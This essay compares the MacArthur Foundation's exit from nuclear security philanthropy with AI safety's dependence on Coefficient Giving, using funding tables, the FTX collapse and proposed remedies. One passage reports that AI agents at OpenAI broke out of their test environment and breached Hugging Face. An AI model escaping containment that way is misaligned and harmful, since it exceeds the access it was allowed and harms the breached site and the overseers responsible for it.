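Federal cuts since 2025 have made it even harder to separate the effects of MacArthur's exit from other causes. *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025), by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, describes layoffs at the Energy Department, the withdrawal of federal grants from outside researchers, and a plan to merge the State Department's two bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation. Any count of people leaving the field after 2024 would therefore include people who had lost government or research jobs for reasons unrelated to MacArthur.

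Toma was therefore probably right that people would leave, but the evidence doesn't show a "massive" loss. The evaluation contains no headcount, and nearly 500 applications for 12 grants suggest that many people still want to do the work, although some applicants may have been new to it. It is even harder to judge whether the loss is irreversible. A useful test would be to track everyone who worked at MacArthur's grantees in 2021 and find out how many were still in the field five years later, and why the others had left.

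### How MacArthur left

MacArthur's staff told the evaluators that a funder should have a concrete plan from the start for ending a programme and should communicate it clearly. They also recommended consulting people on the ground more closely about strategy, and said the foundations still in the field should keep coordinating.

MacArthur designed the Capstone after deciding to leave, which was too late to follow the advice on planning. The evaluation's conclusion calls the end of the programme "planned", but a footnote says MacArthur ended it earlier than originally planned, after the review in late 2020.

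MacArthur did better on communication. After emailing grantees, it held video calls with them and kept funding them for almost three more years. Bronson said she was grateful for the time to prepare. But Palfrey's remark about staying in peace and security left open the possibility that MacArthur would return, and Tierney said his organisation was staying in touch in case it reconsidered. A grantee that thinks its funder may come back has less reason to shrink, merge or look for other donors. Toma had argued that some groups should take the chance to merge or close.

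How far grantees shaped the Capstone is less clear. Two of the pillars matched MacArthur's other priorities. Lead was a joint effort with its climate programme, and Cultivate fitted a foundation-wide commitment to diversity. Groups about to lose their largest funder might have preferred more of the money to go to Preserve.

Coordination with other funders fell furthest short. Valerie Chang said in early 2022 that MacArthur was talking to other donors about the field, but Carnegie did not announce the consortium until April 2025. The consortium's first awards came about two years after MacArthur's last scheduled payments. If the funders had set it up in 2022, MacArthur could have contributed some of its final $30 million, as it had once contributed to N Square, and its grantees could have applied there before their funding ran out.

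## How far AI safety shares the weakness

AI safety depends more heavily on one funder than nuclear security did. MacArthur supplied about a third of private funding for nuclear security. In 2025, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that November) supplied more than 70% of the philanthropic money listed for AI safety. Most of its grant money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

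### How concentrated the money is

The fullest list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for making grants. Manifund last updated it on 1 November, and many of its numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
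| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |
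| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

The $1 billion figure is well sourced. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient expected to move about that much in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. In September, Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) put its AI funding at $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and "over $1 billion" for 2026, with biosecurity counted separately. These figures are commitments, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Grantees will therefore spend much less than $1 billion of Coefficient's money in 2026.

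The other 2026 estimates are less certain. By November the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum that also covers other causes, such as animal welfare. A more cautious estimate would use $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the amount it said in June it was finalising, and $60 million for Astralis, the amount it had raised by August. It would also keep Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels. Coefficient's share would then be 67%.

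Manifund also warns that some money appears twice. For example, BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. Sorting the money by grantmaker also hides that Moskovitz gives through several of them. He is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round in 2026, almost as much as Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which outside evaluators advise several donors. Counting that $34 million with Coefficient's money raises Coefficient's 2026 share from 54% to 56%.

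The omissions from Manifund's table matter less. The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute's $7 million of 2025 grants and the little over $1 million that Founders Pledge reports in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Unpublished grants, including some of Coefficient's own, could be larger.

If the largest funder supplies a share *s* of a field's money and then leaves, the remaining funders must multiply their giving by 1/(1 − *s*) to restore the total.

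| Case | Largest funder's share | Growth the others need |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security before MacArthur's exit | 32% | 1.5-fold |
| AI safety, 2025 | 72% | 3.6-fold |
| AI safety, 2026, as listed | 54% | 2.2-fold |
| AI safety, 2026, cautious count | 67% | 3.1-fold |

The remaining nuclear donors had to increase their giving by half to replace MacArthur's grants, and the new money so far falls well short of that. If Coefficient left AI safety, the other donors would have to at least double their giving. They would also need people to choose the grants. By Manifund's estimates, 75 of the roughly 140 staff who work on AI safety grants at these funders are at Coefficient, and three are at the OpenAI Foundation.

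### The cliff in 2022

AI safety has already been through one sudden loss of funding. FTX's Future Fund announced in February 2022 that it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute $1 billion. In June, the Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million. So in about four months it awarded more for AI than MacArthur gave to nuclear work in an average year. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's awards for all causes had reached $160 million by 1 September.

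FTX collapsed in November. Grantees had already received part of the $160 million, so the fund's unpaid grants probably totalled less than that. The larger loss was the money that organisations, including Longview, had expected in later years.

MacArthur's grantees had almost three years to prepare, while the Future Fund's had no useful warning. Even a signed multi-year grant gave little protection. Fortune reports that Building a Stronger Future, another Bankman-Fried foundation, paused the instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on its grant to the news organisation ProPublica while examining its own finances.

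AI safety survived FTX's collapse because its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was still there, but the field became more dependent on it. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* describes funding after FTX as "even more dramatically concentrated" under Open Philanthropy. Nobody has yet seen how the field would fare if its largest donor failed.

### What the two fields have in common

Some AI safety groups depend on Coefficient far more than the field-wide share suggests. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Coefficient will be Resolution's only funder at first and that Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later. Muehlhauser, replying to comments on his post, said that grantees were trying to diversify but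 that money from elsewhere was scarcer. Toma found the same pattern among MacArthur's grantees.

Results are also hard to show in both fields, though AI safety does have some visible products. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and METR, another non-profit, to investigate. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This is good evidence that Coefficient's money paid for something useful. It is much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is now less likely, and MacArthur's board had evidence of roughly the same quality when it decided to leave nuclear security.

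Carl Robichaud's comparison of the two fields is mostly about uncertainty. On Hear This Idea, he called AI "trickier" than nuclear weapons because people disagreed about how large the risk was, how soon it would come, and whether it existed at all. The range of possible harm from nuclear war is narrower. He thought such a war would be terrible but probably would not threaten all of humanity.

In the same interview he said that philanthropists needed to make commitments that did not depend on showing progress every year. He was talking about nuclear policy, where governments make the decisions, so applying his point to AI safety is an inference. It fits attempts to influence governments or prepare for a rare opening better than it fits technical research, where a funder can often check within a year whether a monitoring method catches the behaviour it is supposed to catch. The greater uncertainty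 about AI makes a lack of yearly progress less informative, but it also gives a donor more reason to change course when evidence does arrive.

AI safety has one weakness that nuclear security lacked. Its next large donors will probably owe their fortunes to the companies whose products its researchers examine. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That estimate assumes about $370 billion in assets and a 10% annual payout, and only part of the money would go to AI safety. *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies just when scrutiny might be most needed.

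For now this is mainly a forecast, since the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune came from Facebook. But the OpenAI Foundation already accounts for 13% of the 2026 total and 29% of the money outside Coefficient. A crash in AI shares could therefore take away some of the donors who would be expected to replace Coefficient. It could also shrink the Facebook fortune, since Facebook's parent company has invested heavily in AI.

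### What is different about AI safety

Growth is the strongest reason for optimism. The nuclear field may already have been shrinking when MacArthur left, whereas the listed money for AI safety more than tripled in a year. Funders other than Coefficient expect to give $852 million in 2026, more than the whole field received in 2025. Even on the cautious count, they would give $482 million, or 85% of the 2025 total. In dollars alone, losing Coefficient would set AI safety back by a year or so.

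The setback for particular groups would be much worse, because they are hiring in reliance on their new budgets. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. An organisation that triples its staff and then loses its main funder would have to dismiss two-thirds of its people to return to its old size.

New funders are arriving, but others have left. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. The Long-Term Future Fund, however, used to give $5–6 million a year, gave only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never materialised. These were small donors in a growing field, so their exits did little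 to reduce total funding, though they may have affected people who relied on them for a first grant.

Companies and governments also pay for AI safety work. Safety researchers employed by companies would still have jobs if Coefficient closed. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project combines government, company and philanthropic money in a fund of more than £27 million. But computing time doesn't pay salaries, and a company is a poor source of funding for an investigation of itself. Berger also told Smith that government institutes had struggled to keep staff. Federal spending was no substitute for MacArthur's grants in the nuclear field either.

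The main donors may also be more committed than a foundation's board. Tuna says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she came to feel the urgency of AI as progress accelerated. She expects many grants to fail, and looks for signs that incremental progress is possible even when the final goal is distant, which is a more forgiving test than MacArthur's "line of sight". Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes Good Ventures as eager to give faster.

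Still, MacArthur stayed in nuclear security for about four decades, while Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety only in 2015. A board can lose interest when its president changes, as MacArthur's seems to have done. Tuna and Moskovitz, as living donors, avoid that risk, but their plans depend on their health, marriage, fortune and opinions. Tuna says they are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which donors use up their wealth instead of preserving it. Unless other donors take over, AI safety will eventually face a steep drop in funding even if Good Ventures never loses interest.

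### What would reduce the exposure

Coefficient Giving itself wants more large funders. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it told prospective donors that it could typically offer them grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to support some areas and organisations. Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors to its advice, but if the estimate is even roughly right, concentrated funding already leaves good work unfunded. Donors who follow that advice would make the field's income more secure, but the same people would still choose the grants.

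A second donor of MacArthur's size would have helped the nuclear groups more than any other remedy. AI safety's main shortage is skilled staff. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and wrote that failing to make such a hire usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year.

This shortage matters to the choice between doubling Coefficient and creating a second funder of the same size. On the 2026 figures, either would raise the field's total to about $2.85 billion. A doubled Coefficient would provide 70% of the money, and if it left, the other funders would have to give 3.3 times as much to replace it. Two equal Coefficients would provide 35% each, and if one left, the remaining funders would have to give 1.5 times as much. That would be an improvement but hardly safe, since AI safety would still be about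 as concentrated as nuclear security was before MacArthur left.

Having two funders has benefits beyond reducing the risk of a sudden loss of funding. If a programme officer at one misjudges a proposal, the applicant can try the other. The funders can also specialise, since assessing a $100,000 grant for a new group takes different skills from assessing a $100 million one. And a scandal at one wouldn't discredit the whole field.

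There are serious objections to adding more funders. A second funder like Coefficient would probably recruit from the first, so the field might pay for two offices whose staff hold the same opinions. New grantmakers make more mistakes at first, and two funders can unknowingly pay for the same thing. More independent funders also make it more likely that somebody will back a harmful project, which is called the unilateralist's curse. If each independent funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is about 10% with two funders and 40% with ten.

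These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the curse is a much stronger argument against having dozens of funders than against adding a second. A lone funder has no peer to object to a risky grant, whereas two funders can discuss it beforehand. If AI wealth arrives on the scale Berger expects, the second Coefficient is the better use of it, even if it is clumsy for a few years.

Splitting the existing Coefficient would achieve less. If Good Ventures financed both halves, they could disagree about grants but would lose their income together. Moskovitz's contribution to the Survival and Flourishing Fund has the same limit, because it gives more people a say over grants but the money still comes from one donor. A real split would require separate endowments. Suppose a funder has a 10% chance of leaving within a decade, and each half would have the same chance and decide independently.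 Splitting the funder would cut the chance of losing everything from 10% to 1%, but raise the chance of losing at least half from 10% to 19%. The expected loss would be unchanged, but a loss would usually be half the money rather than all of it. Two independent halves of MacArthur would have given the nuclear groups the same protection, but would have needed a second board and staff.

Multi-year operating grants are easier to arrange, and Coefficient already makes some. But they make it harder for a funder to drop weak work or respond to new evidence, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI. Such grants from MacArthur's Capstone gave ten nuclear organisations some time but little financial security. Longer grants made earlier, with end dates spread over several years, would have helped them more. The collapse of FTX is a reason for donors also to pay in advance or put the money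 where their own creditors cannot reach it.

Reserves protect a grantee even when the donor gives no warning. A group that gets 72% of its income from one donor and holds six months of spending in reserve could cover the loss of that donor for a little over eight months without cuts. If the donor supplied 32%, the same reserve would last about 19 months. The drawback is that the money sits idle while there is urgent work to do, and other donors may give elsewhere because the group has large reserves. Reserves would have helped the nuclear groups, though less than they would have helped the Future Fund's grantees, who had no time to raise other money.

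A cap on one donor's share of a budget could greatly reduce funding. Under a 50% cap, a donor can give no more than everyone else combined. If Coefficient had applied that rule to the field as a whole in 2025, it would have given $157 million instead of $409 million, and Resolution could not have started with a single funder. In the nuclear field, a cap would have made the most dependent groups smaller before MacArthur left, so they would have had less to lose, mainly because they had received less. A better rule would let a new group start with one donor and require it to find others over, say, five years, though this works only if other donors exist.

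Government funding can be larger than any of this, but it carries political risk. A group that criticises a ministry can't safely rely on it for salaries, and official programmes often exclude the independent groups that philanthropy supports. AI Forge, a joint programme of two American research agencies, offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million, but only to university-led projects. Federal grants might have filled part of the nuclear groups' funding gap after 2023, but any group that used them that way would have been exposed to the federal cuts that began in 2025.
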